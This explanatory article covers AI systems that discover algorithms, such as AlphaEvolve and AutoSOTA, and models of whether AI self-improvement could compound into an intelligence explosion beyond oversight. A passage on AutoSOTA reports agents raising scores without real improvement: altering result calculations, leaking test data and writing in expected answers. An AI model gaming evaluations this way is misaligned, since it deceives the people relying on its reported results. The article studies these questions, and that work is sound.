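# AI Systems That Discover Algorithms for Building AI: Self-Improvement, Concentration in Few Companies, and Oversight

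## What is the worry about AI systems that discover algorithms?

An algorithm-discovery system uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search for better algorithms. The model proposes a piece of code, an automatic test (the evaluator) runs and scores it, and the model uses the best versions as starting points for its next proposals. Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied such systems to open problems in mathematics, scheduling in Google's data centres, and the software that trains Google's own language models.

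If AI can improve the methods for building AI, such as training software, each model may help build a better one, which then helps more. Only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for profit, so they have good commercial reasons to keep useful algorithms secret. People outside these companies might not learn how fast the work is going until the results are already in use.

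### Algorithms, training and compute

An algorithm is a procedure precise enough for a machine to follow. For example, a simple algorithm for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible is to put each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. A better algorithm may use fewer bins, and the only extra effort is in finding it. A version of this problem arises in data centres, where the items are computing jobs and the bins are machines.

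A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to guess the next word in a text. The numbers start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. The training program feeds the model text, compares each guess with the actual next word, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages replace the fixed text with tasks. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts a programming problem many times, and training adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Nearly all of this computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), so even a slightly faster way to multiply them can interest an AI company.

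AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and serve finished models to customers, and there isn't enough for all three. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in the June 2026 Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that customer demand leaves less compute for research.

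A better algorithm acts like more compute because it gets the same result from fewer operations. Roughly,

E = A × C

where C is the physical compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the "effective" compute: what the old algorithms would have needed to do as well. Doubling A does as much for E as doubling C, without a single new chip.

The Hindustan Times article gives a small example. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 168 hours to train on 32 chips. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works at Anthropic, trained a model of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips. This reduced the chip-hours from 5,376 to 24, a factor of 224, though part of the reduction came from newer chips rather than better algorithms. After more months of work, Karpathy had cut the time to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the task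 to an AI agent, which within a week cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes, an 18% improvement. If the hardware stayed the same, as the account implies, the machine could now do about 1.22 times as much training in a day. The agent's changes were ordinary, such as better starting values for the training run, but Karpathy had missed them.

An algorithm has an advantage over a chip because, once someone has found it, a company can run it on every suitable machine it owns. An algorithm is also easy to copy, which gives the company a reason to keep it secret.

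### From Good's machine to AlphaEvolve

The idea of AI that improves AI goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to this paper.

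Good saw benefits in such a machine as well as dangers. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he attached the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which nobody did. His argument can still hold despite the failed forecast, but it assumes a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and it doesn't establish how much better each successor would be.

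In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced a more modest system, FunSearch (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023). A user supplies a rough starting program and a procedure for scoring programs. FunSearch picks programs from a pool, has a language model write variations on them, scores the variations and returns the best to the pool. In some settings it found the largest known cap sets (sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line), and it also found rules for packing bins that beat the established ones. What Fawzi and Romera Paredes call a "self-improving loop" improves the pool of programs but leaves the language model unchanged.

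AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs on Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one of the system's discoveries cut Gemini's own training time by 1%, which by the formula above is worth about 1% more compute for training. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in the technical account, *AlphaEvolve*, call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months to reach the next version of the system. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its next AI chips.

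### The argument in four claims

The worry is really a chain of claims:

1. Algorithm-discovery systems improve the algorithms that companies use to build AI models.
2. Better models discover better algorithms, so progress may compound.
3. Only a few companies have the models and the compute to run this loop, and they keep the results private.
4. Speed and secrecy together outrun oversight.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so each gets its own test in what follows.

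The claim that such systems improve the building of AI has the most direct support, since Google deployed AlphaEvolve's discoveries. But it applies only to tasks that can be tested automatically, which Novikov and colleagues name as the system's main limitation. A program can time a piece of code in seconds, but scoring the choice of a research direction is much harder. The claim could therefore stay true of only a small part of AI research and development, while people do the rest.

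Gains compound only if better models are also better at finding improvements. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with a stronger language model inside it, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. This makes a feedback loop possible, but not necessarily fast. A model that costs 1% less to train isn't necessarily 1% better at finding the next saving, and if each round yields less than the one before, improvement tapers off.

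The evidence on concentration is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type and notes that such systems typically rely on closed models and a great deal of compute. Yet its own system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers, and the system became generally available in July 2026. Google does not keep every result private either, since Novikov and colleagues printed the data-centre scheduling rule in full. But customers who rent AlphaEvolve do not get Gemini's training code or the machines to train a rival, so access to the tool has spread further than the ability to use it to improve the models it runs on.

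OpenAI gave an early warning about oversight in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes. The framework describes an AI that improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself, until a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer in 2025 that this would speed things up just when the most extreme risks emerge and caution matters most. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't respond to what they can't see. But the researchers whom Transformer interviewed doubted that companies were hiding far stronger models at the time, partly because a company's valuation depends on investors believing in its technical lead. The fourth claim requires a loop that is both fast and secret, because regulators could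 at least react to a fast loop in plain view, and a slow secret one would leave time for audits or leaks to expose it.

### Assisted and autonomous self-improvement

Much of the disagreement is about what people still do when AI systems help build better AI systems. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional late in 2026, in a post that he says reflects only his own views. He calls it "weak recursion" when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. "Strong recursion" is a technology that "can autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". As far as anyone knows, Ball writes, this has never happened. Even humans, who pass on more knowledge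 with each generation, do not design their children's brains.

AI self-improvement can be assisted, where AI does part of the work while people choose the goals and approve the results, or autonomous, where AI plans and builds its successor with little or no human involvement.

AlphaEvolve is on the assisted side. A person decides what to optimise, writes the evaluator and supplies a first program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, describes experts who spent many months refining their problem statements and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

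There is a wide range between the two kinds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about AI use inside the company, borrows a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Coding agents at OpenAI now contribute to all of these, but high-level planning makes up a minimal share of their output, and people still set priorities and judge results. Autonomous self-improvement would require AI to take over the deciding too, as well as some unglamorous jobs. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

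Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at OpenAI and Anthropic and almost none of the strong kind. He works for a frontier developer and so has an interest in that conclusion, but his reason is fair. When a company reports that its models improve faster on well-specified tasks, he thinks one should ask who specified them, and he suspects that people very often did. He also sets a demanding standard for human control, which must exist "not just in name but in actual fact", so a manager who approves plans she can no longer follow would not meet it.

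Even assisted self-improvement could raise AI capabilities over the next year or so faster than anything yet seen, according to Ball, who opposes banning it. The compounding in the second claim can also begin before AI research is fully autonomous. A CSET report quoted in the Hindustan Times article says that as AI takes over a larger fraction of the research, the boost to productivity could grow tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Human involvement still limits the speed of assisted self-improvement, at least for as long as the work has to wait for a person's judgement.

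The usual term for this, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), blurs the distinction. OpenAI describes today's assisted work as "progress toward RSI" and uses "full RSI" for a state that it does not yet know how to reach safely. Reporters covering the same post define the term differently. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, defines it as AI designing and building the next generation of models "with little human intervention". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* requires only that AI helps to develop better AI.

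Companies also differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the article's two reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that such systems do not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". These statements don't contradict each other, because they rely on different definitions.

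Elon Musk came close to using both senses at once. According to the Los Angeles Times article, he said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. He expected full automation by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest.

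## How does an algorithm-discovery system improve the training of AI models?

So far, algorithm-discovery systems have improved training mostly by making the computation faster. Training a model such as Gemini means running the same pieces of code an enormous number of times, and AlphaEvolve looks for faster versions that do the same job. The search improves the code but does not train the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve. Google then uses the improved code to train the next Gemini.

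### How AlphaEvolve searches

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares the search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Novikov and colleagues describe the steps in AlphaEvolve's white paper.

A person first writes a complete program for the problem, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and everything else stays fixed. The person also writes the evaluator, which returns one or more scores, where higher is better. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, companies that rent AlphaEvolve are responsible for the evaluator, while Google supplies the models, the store of programs and the machinery that writes the prompts.

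AlphaEvolve then assembles a prompt for the language model from one program in its store (the "parent"), several other earlier programs for inspiration, and the scores of all these programs. The user can include background material such as equations or a research paper. To get more varied proposals, AlphaEvolve can also randomly vary the prompt's wording or have the model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate store.

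The model usually replies with edits to the parent program. Each edit contains a passage of the existing code and its replacement, which makes it practical to change a few lines in a file of several hundred. The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick proposals, and the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added a better one.

The evaluator can test each new program in stages. It starts with small, easy cases, which filter out broken code using little compute, and only programs that do well on them go on to harder cases. A language model can also grade qualities the user cares about that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple the code is. AlphaEvolve needs few enough candidates that Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours testing each one.

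AlphaEvolve returns promising programs to the store. If it kept only the top scorers, the search would soon produce only small variations on one idea, so it borrows from two older techniques. The first, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features other than score and keeps the best in each group, so a short program competes only with other short programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. The second divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, which stops one early success from taking over all of them.

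AlphaEvolve proposes and scores as many programs as it can within a set compute budget, and the user takes the best one. Novikov and colleagues describe no test for when the search has finished, so even a good result may not be the best possible.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much the rest of the system adds to the language model by switching off parts of it one at a time on a matrix-multiplication problem. The results got clearly worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time, left out the background material, or used only a small model. Repeatedly asking a good model the same question works much less well than using the full system, even with the same compute.

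FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, used the same basic loop under tighter limits. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from its language model, and required a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve edits whole files, needs only thousands of samples, and can run tests for hours on AI chips. The ability to test on AI chips probably matters most for AI training, because a test on an ordinary processor can't measure how fast code will run on an AI chip.

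### Two rounds of a small example

Suppose a chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and an engineer wants a rule for choosing the tile width. In this invented example, each tile takes one unit of time per unit of width, plus 40 units to start. A tile that sticks out past the edge of the matrix takes as long as a full one, and a tile wider than 256 doesn't fit into the chip's memory. The evaluator tries each rule on three matrices and adds up the times. The score is the rule's speed relative to the starting rule, which scores 100.

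| Round | Rule for the tile width | Matrix 256 wide | Matrix 384 wide | Matrix 640 wide | Total time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Always 64 | 416 | 624 | 1,040 | 2,080 | 100 |
| 1 | Always 512 | fails | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | Always 128 | 336 | 504 | 840 | 1,680 | 124 |
| 1 | Always 256 | 296 | 592 | 888 | 1,776 | 117 |
| 2 | 256 if it divides the matrix exactly, otherwise 128 | 296 | 504 | 840 | 1,640 | 127 |
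| 2 | The widest tile up to 256 that divides the matrix exactly | 296 | 464 | 800 | 1,560 | 133 |

The 512 rule fails the first test, which takes the least compute, so the evaluator runs no more tests on it. The store keeps the 128 rule because it has the highest score. It also keeps the 256 rule, which is slower overall but the fastest on the narrowest matrix. In the second round, the prompt contains both rules with their times. One proposal combines them. The other builds on the 256 rule, which a store with room for only one program would have discarded. That rule did well on the first matrix because it fits exactly, so the new proposal looks for an exact fit every time.

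The winning rule has a serious flaw, though. If a matrix is 257 units wide, the only tile that fits exactly is one unit wide, because 257 is prime. The rule would cut the matrix into 257 tiles and take 10,537 units of time, compared with 520 for the starting rule. The score doesn't reflect this flaw because the evaluator's author didn't include such a matrix.

### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

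Google's engineers faced a real version of this problem. Gemini's training depends on a kernel (a small program tuned to run fast on a particular kind of chip) that multiplies matrices in tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and many other factors. The engineers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, then used half to guide the search and the other half to check that the winning rule worked on new shapes. The evaluator timed each rule on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

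The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, which accounts for the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The search changed only the tile sizes, so it could not introduce errors into the arithmetic itself. Days of automated experiments replaced expert work that would have taken several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement the same week.

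This gain is unrelated to AlphaEvolve's most publicised mathematical result, a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, took 49. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the new method has much practical value. He points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. If the matrices contain only real numbers, the new method takes between 50 and 144 real multiplications.

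The data-centre result is simple enough to explain in full. Google's scheduler, Borg, has to choose a machine for each incoming job. If a job uses up a machine's processor capacity but leaves most of its memory free, nothing else can run there and the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each available machine the score

score = −(x + y + x/y + y/x)

where x is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and y is the share of its free memory. The last two terms are smallest when x and y are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use both in the same proportion. A machine on which the job takes half of each scores −3. One on which it takes 90% of the processor capacity and 30% of the memory scores about −4.5, so Borg would prefer the first.

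AlphaEvolve developed this rule from the one Google was already using, and a simulator loaded with past workloads scored the candidates. Google then deployed the rule in all its data centres and measured that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers can read and debug it.

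The other two results have less to do with training. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32% and the code around it by 15%. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. The kernel was for running a finished model, so any saving comes when people use the model. For the chip result, AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues add that software used at a later stage of chip design had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

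By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had also produced a circuit design that Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken months. It also cut unnecessary writing in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Chips matter to the feedback loop because they speed up everything that runs on them, but Google DeepMind's update does not include a figure for what the new circuit saves or a new figure for Gemini's training time.

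Except for Klarna's, these results all come from Google's measurements of its own systems. Davis, who stresses that he is no expert on the engineering, wrote in June 2025 that the industrial gains "do seem impressive" but that Google had given too little information to judge them in depth. He asked how much human time each result had taken, how many attempts with different settings had failed, and how much computing they had used. The 2026 update lists successes but doesn't include this information, which matters because a 1% saving on training means less if experts had to spend months setting up the search. Google DeepMind reported setting up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, whereas the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed many months.

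### Why a 23% faster kernel saves only 1%

The two published figures for the kernel make it possible to work out how much of Gemini's training time it took up. If the kernel accounts for a share f of the total, and the new rule removes a fraction s of the kernel's time, then the saving is

f × s = 0.01

If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, then it took about 4.3% of the training time (0.01/0.23). If it means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, then the kernel takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23), and its share of the training time was about 5.3%. Both shares are estimates, because the 23% is an average over different matrix shapes and the 1% cut in training time is a rounded figure. The true share could be as low as 2% or as high as 8%.

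Even if the kernel took no time at all, training time would therefore fall by only about 4 or 5%. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes. AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of the possible saving from this kernel, so less remains for a second search to save.

Large gains have to come from speeding up many parts of the training run. If each discovery cuts the remaining training time by 1%, halving the total takes 69 discoveries. A 23% speed-up in every part of the run would cut the total by around a fifth. The engineering time saved may therefore matter more than the 1% itself. No company would spend months of expert work on each of 69 small kernels, but it might well spend a few days of automated search on each.

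The limit applies only to discoveries that speed up one part of the computation. A learning method that produces the same model with less training shortens the whole training run. The improved starting values that Karpathy's agent found are a small example. Klarna's doubled speed also shows that some training runs have far more room for improvement than Gemini's, though Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention.

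Novikov and colleagues suggest another route, which they had not yet tried. Google could train its next language model on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the model produces solutions of that quality without the long search. They expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. The gains would then extend beyond lower training costs to the model's abilities, which is closer to the feedback loop people fear.

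### When the score is slow or misleading

AlphaEvolve needs a score that is practical to compute thousands of times and reliable enough that a higher score means real progress. Timing a kernel meets both conditions, but a lot of AI research doesn't. The only sure way to test a new learning method is to train a model with it. At 100 compute-hours per test, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours. Even then, each test would train only a small model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Where no automatic test exists, as with the choice of a research direction, a language model can rate ideas instead, but Novikov and colleagues had not tuned AlphaEvolve for this.

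A score that is exact and easy to compute isn't enough either, as a team at the German Aerospace Center found. In *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs*, Hoppe, Röhrig-Zöllner and Knechtges (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, on a problem about tensor networks. These are sets of many-dimensional grids of numbers that a computer has to multiply together, and the order of the multiplications can change the amount of arithmetic enormously. Finding the best order is very hard, but the problem is exceptionally well suited to this kind of search because the operations a given order needs are easy to count without carrying them out.

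On medium-sized networks, the best program found orders that needed about 47 times fewer operations than those from the fast setting of a standard software library, and about six times fewer than those from the library's more thorough settings. On small networks, the advantage over the fast setting was only about 15%. On large ones, the program ran for so long that the team got no usable comparison on the full test set. Much as in the tile example, the score did not penalise programs that became far too slow on large networks, because the team had evolved the program on small ones with a ten-minute time limit.

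The results depended heavily on the choice of language model and on luck. Hoppe and colleagues used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the first comparison, only one of them, a fairly small model from OpenAI, beat the low-compute setting on small networks, and repeated runs with the same model gave quite different results. Small changes in how the score was defined also had odd effects. For example, programs evolved to maximize the median saving had a lower median saving than programs evolved to maximize the worst-case saving.

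The team concluded that the winning program consisted of "known approaches with minor modifications". It had grown from four lines of code to 164, with few comments and no references, so they had to trace its ideas by hand. The one unusual ingredient was a formula for weighing options against each other. They could find neither a precedent nor a justification for it, and would have taken it for a mistake if it hadn't worked. The team acknowledges that the study covered only one search program and one task, and used none of the strongest commercial models, so we can't tell from it what AlphaEvolve with a 2026 Gemini would have found.

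An old method applied in the right place, as with Karpathy's agent, saves a company just as much compute as a new one, so novelty matters less for the question of speed. But there may be a limited number of good old ideas that nobody has yet applied to a given training program. If most of the gains come from those ideas, gains should become rarer as the search uses them up.

### Systems that run whole experiments

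AlphaEvolve works on code that a person has prepared, inside a fixed loop that people designed. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) notes that such systems share this kind of loop, and that a separate line of research has agents rewrite their own code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Other projects leave the agents unchanged but give them more of the researcher's work.

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from a group based mainly at Tsinghua University. It is named after the "state of the art", the best published result on a task. The system starts from a published AI paper, finds the code and data, gets the program to run, reproduces the reported result, and then tries to beat it. Eight agents divide the work. For example, one repairs crashes and another lists ideas. If three attempts in a row have only adjusted numerical settings, the next must change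 part of the method itself.

AutoSOTA improved on the original method in 105 of 125 papers, taking about five hours per paper. Li and colleagues class 64 of these improvements as changes to the algorithm and the rest as better settings. In one case, AutoSOTA found a bug in a program that speeds up the output of language models. Fixing the bug, along with some smaller changes, raised the output by 13%.

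However, the 125 papers were an easy selection. Li and colleagues began with 2,347 papers that had usable code, tried 745 of them, and dropped those whose software wouldn't install or whose main experiment took more than four hours on one AI chip. Experiments at a frontier developer can be much larger. Most of the gains were also small. Li and colleagues put the average at nearly 10%, but their averages for the two types of improvement, 8.8% for algorithms and 5.7% for settings, imply about 7.6%. About half of the gains they list are below 2.7%, and 23 of the 105 are below 1%. Since AutoSOTA tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best, some of the smallest gains may be due to luck.

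A whole experiment also gives an agent more ways to raise the score without improving anything. The agent can change how the program calculates its results, let test data leak into the training, or write in the expected answers. In early trials, Li and colleagues saw such behaviour more often than they had expected. They then added a list of forbidden changes and an agent to enforce it, but still classed 20 of the 125 attempts as invalid.

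## When would such a loop speed up, and when would it fade?

Improvements of a few per cent can compound into a runaway loop or dwindle to almost nothing, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Each improvement lets AI do more research, which brings the next one closer, but it also uses up an idea, which makes the next one harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps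 doubling. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and every later doubling is faster than the one before. Taken literally, this version reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only in the first, because each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before while the workforce doubles.

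### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a growth model of this kind in 1995, for technology in general, and most estimates for AI build on it. If S is the efficiency of AI software, a simple form of the model is

growth rate of S = k × effort ÷ S^(1/r)

where effort is the amount of research going on at the time and k is a constant. More effort raises the growth rate. A higher S lowers it, because the easy ideas have gone. The returns to research, r, determine how quickly they go: S doubles r times for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If r is 2, doubling the total makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient.

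As long as people do the research, effort depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, a doubling of S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in step with S. The formula then becomes

growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

Growth speeds up as S rises if r is above 1, which makes the exponent positive, and slows down if r is below 1, which makes it negative. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2 and 1.19 times at r = 0.8. The table gives an example in which the first doubling takes 100 days.

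| Days needed for | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd doubling | 119 | 100 | 89 |
| 5th doubling | 200 | 100 | 63 |
| 10th doubling | 476 | 100 | 35 |
| All ten doublings | 2,461 | 1,000 | 628 |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, which takes less than two years at r = 1.2 and nearly seven at r = 0.8. Davidson's more dramatic scenario, in Transformer, is a thousandfold gain in a single year, which at r = 1.2 would require the first doubling to take about 58 days. This fits Forethought's rough guess that the doubling time, then about six months, would fall to a month or two once AI did all the research, because companies could run far more AI researchers than they have human ones.

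A loop that fades can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

The model's infinite growth can't happen in reality, because there is a physical limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. As software approaches that limit, r must fall to zero. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought sees no good reason to expect it just above the level of a human researcher, since humans are probably simply the first animals clever enough to do science.

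The model also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort, however many are working in parallel. In practice, some would duplicate each other's work. Adding a penalty for this duplication leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler.

The formula also allows rounds of improvement of any length, but training the most powerful models takes months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential. Eth and Davidson had suggested that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut the length of a run to a third and use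 the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### Work that only people can do

AI does only part of the research today, and as it speeds up that part, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster than people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a research team instead of a training run. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed five times.

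If the human share stayed at 20%, the loop would therefore fade even with r well above 1, because total effort could never exceed five times what people managed alone. The loop can keep speeding up only if that share keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better AI technology both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Cutting the human share from 20% to 10% raises the limit on total effort from five to ten times the human-only level, and cutting it to 1% raises the limit to 100 times. If each doubling of software efficiency also halved the human share, the limit would rise as fast as S does, much as if AI did everything.

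*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that an explosion is still possible even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough. But the evidence for this is indirect, and that condition is hard to meet if the last tasks to be automated are the ones that have no automatic test.

AI may also improve some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". As with Gemini's kernel, progress would stall once the parts that AI can improve took up almost none of the training time. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, while other algorithms have improved by factors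 of thousands. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, for example in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

For the same reason, they think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities in the near term than in everything. It could rapidly improve at optimising code and proving theorems without getting much better at messier work. That would be enough to keep the loop going if those are the abilities AI research needs.

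### Ideas need experiments

An all-AI research staff would still need chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as many chips to experiment with.

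Whether this stops the loop depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from companies' past spending. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this response. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company uses σ% more compute per employee.

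If σ is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce chips, and the loop leads to an explosion as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But then a constant number of human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

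Researchers estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58 from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the relative cost of labour doubled. Taken alone, this estimate supports the prediction of an explosion in AI progress.

The second version measures compute by how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, because a new algorithm may need testing on a model near the size of the largest ones, and those keep growing. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore either allow an explosion or nearly rule it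 out, depending on what counts as an experiment.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is far from the Epoch AI estimate. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over the decade.

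Forethought lists several ways in which AI researchers might make progress without more chips. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the important results are in, or work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts. They could also learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

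Forethought's other argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, they could all run experiments at that scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't help. The same algorithms also make frontier models more powerful, so a company can't run any more frontier-scale experiments than before. Small experiments help only if what works in a small model also works in a large one.

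Much past progress in algorithms may have come from methods that help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies stopped adding chips, those methods would help less, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

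### What the main estimates rest on

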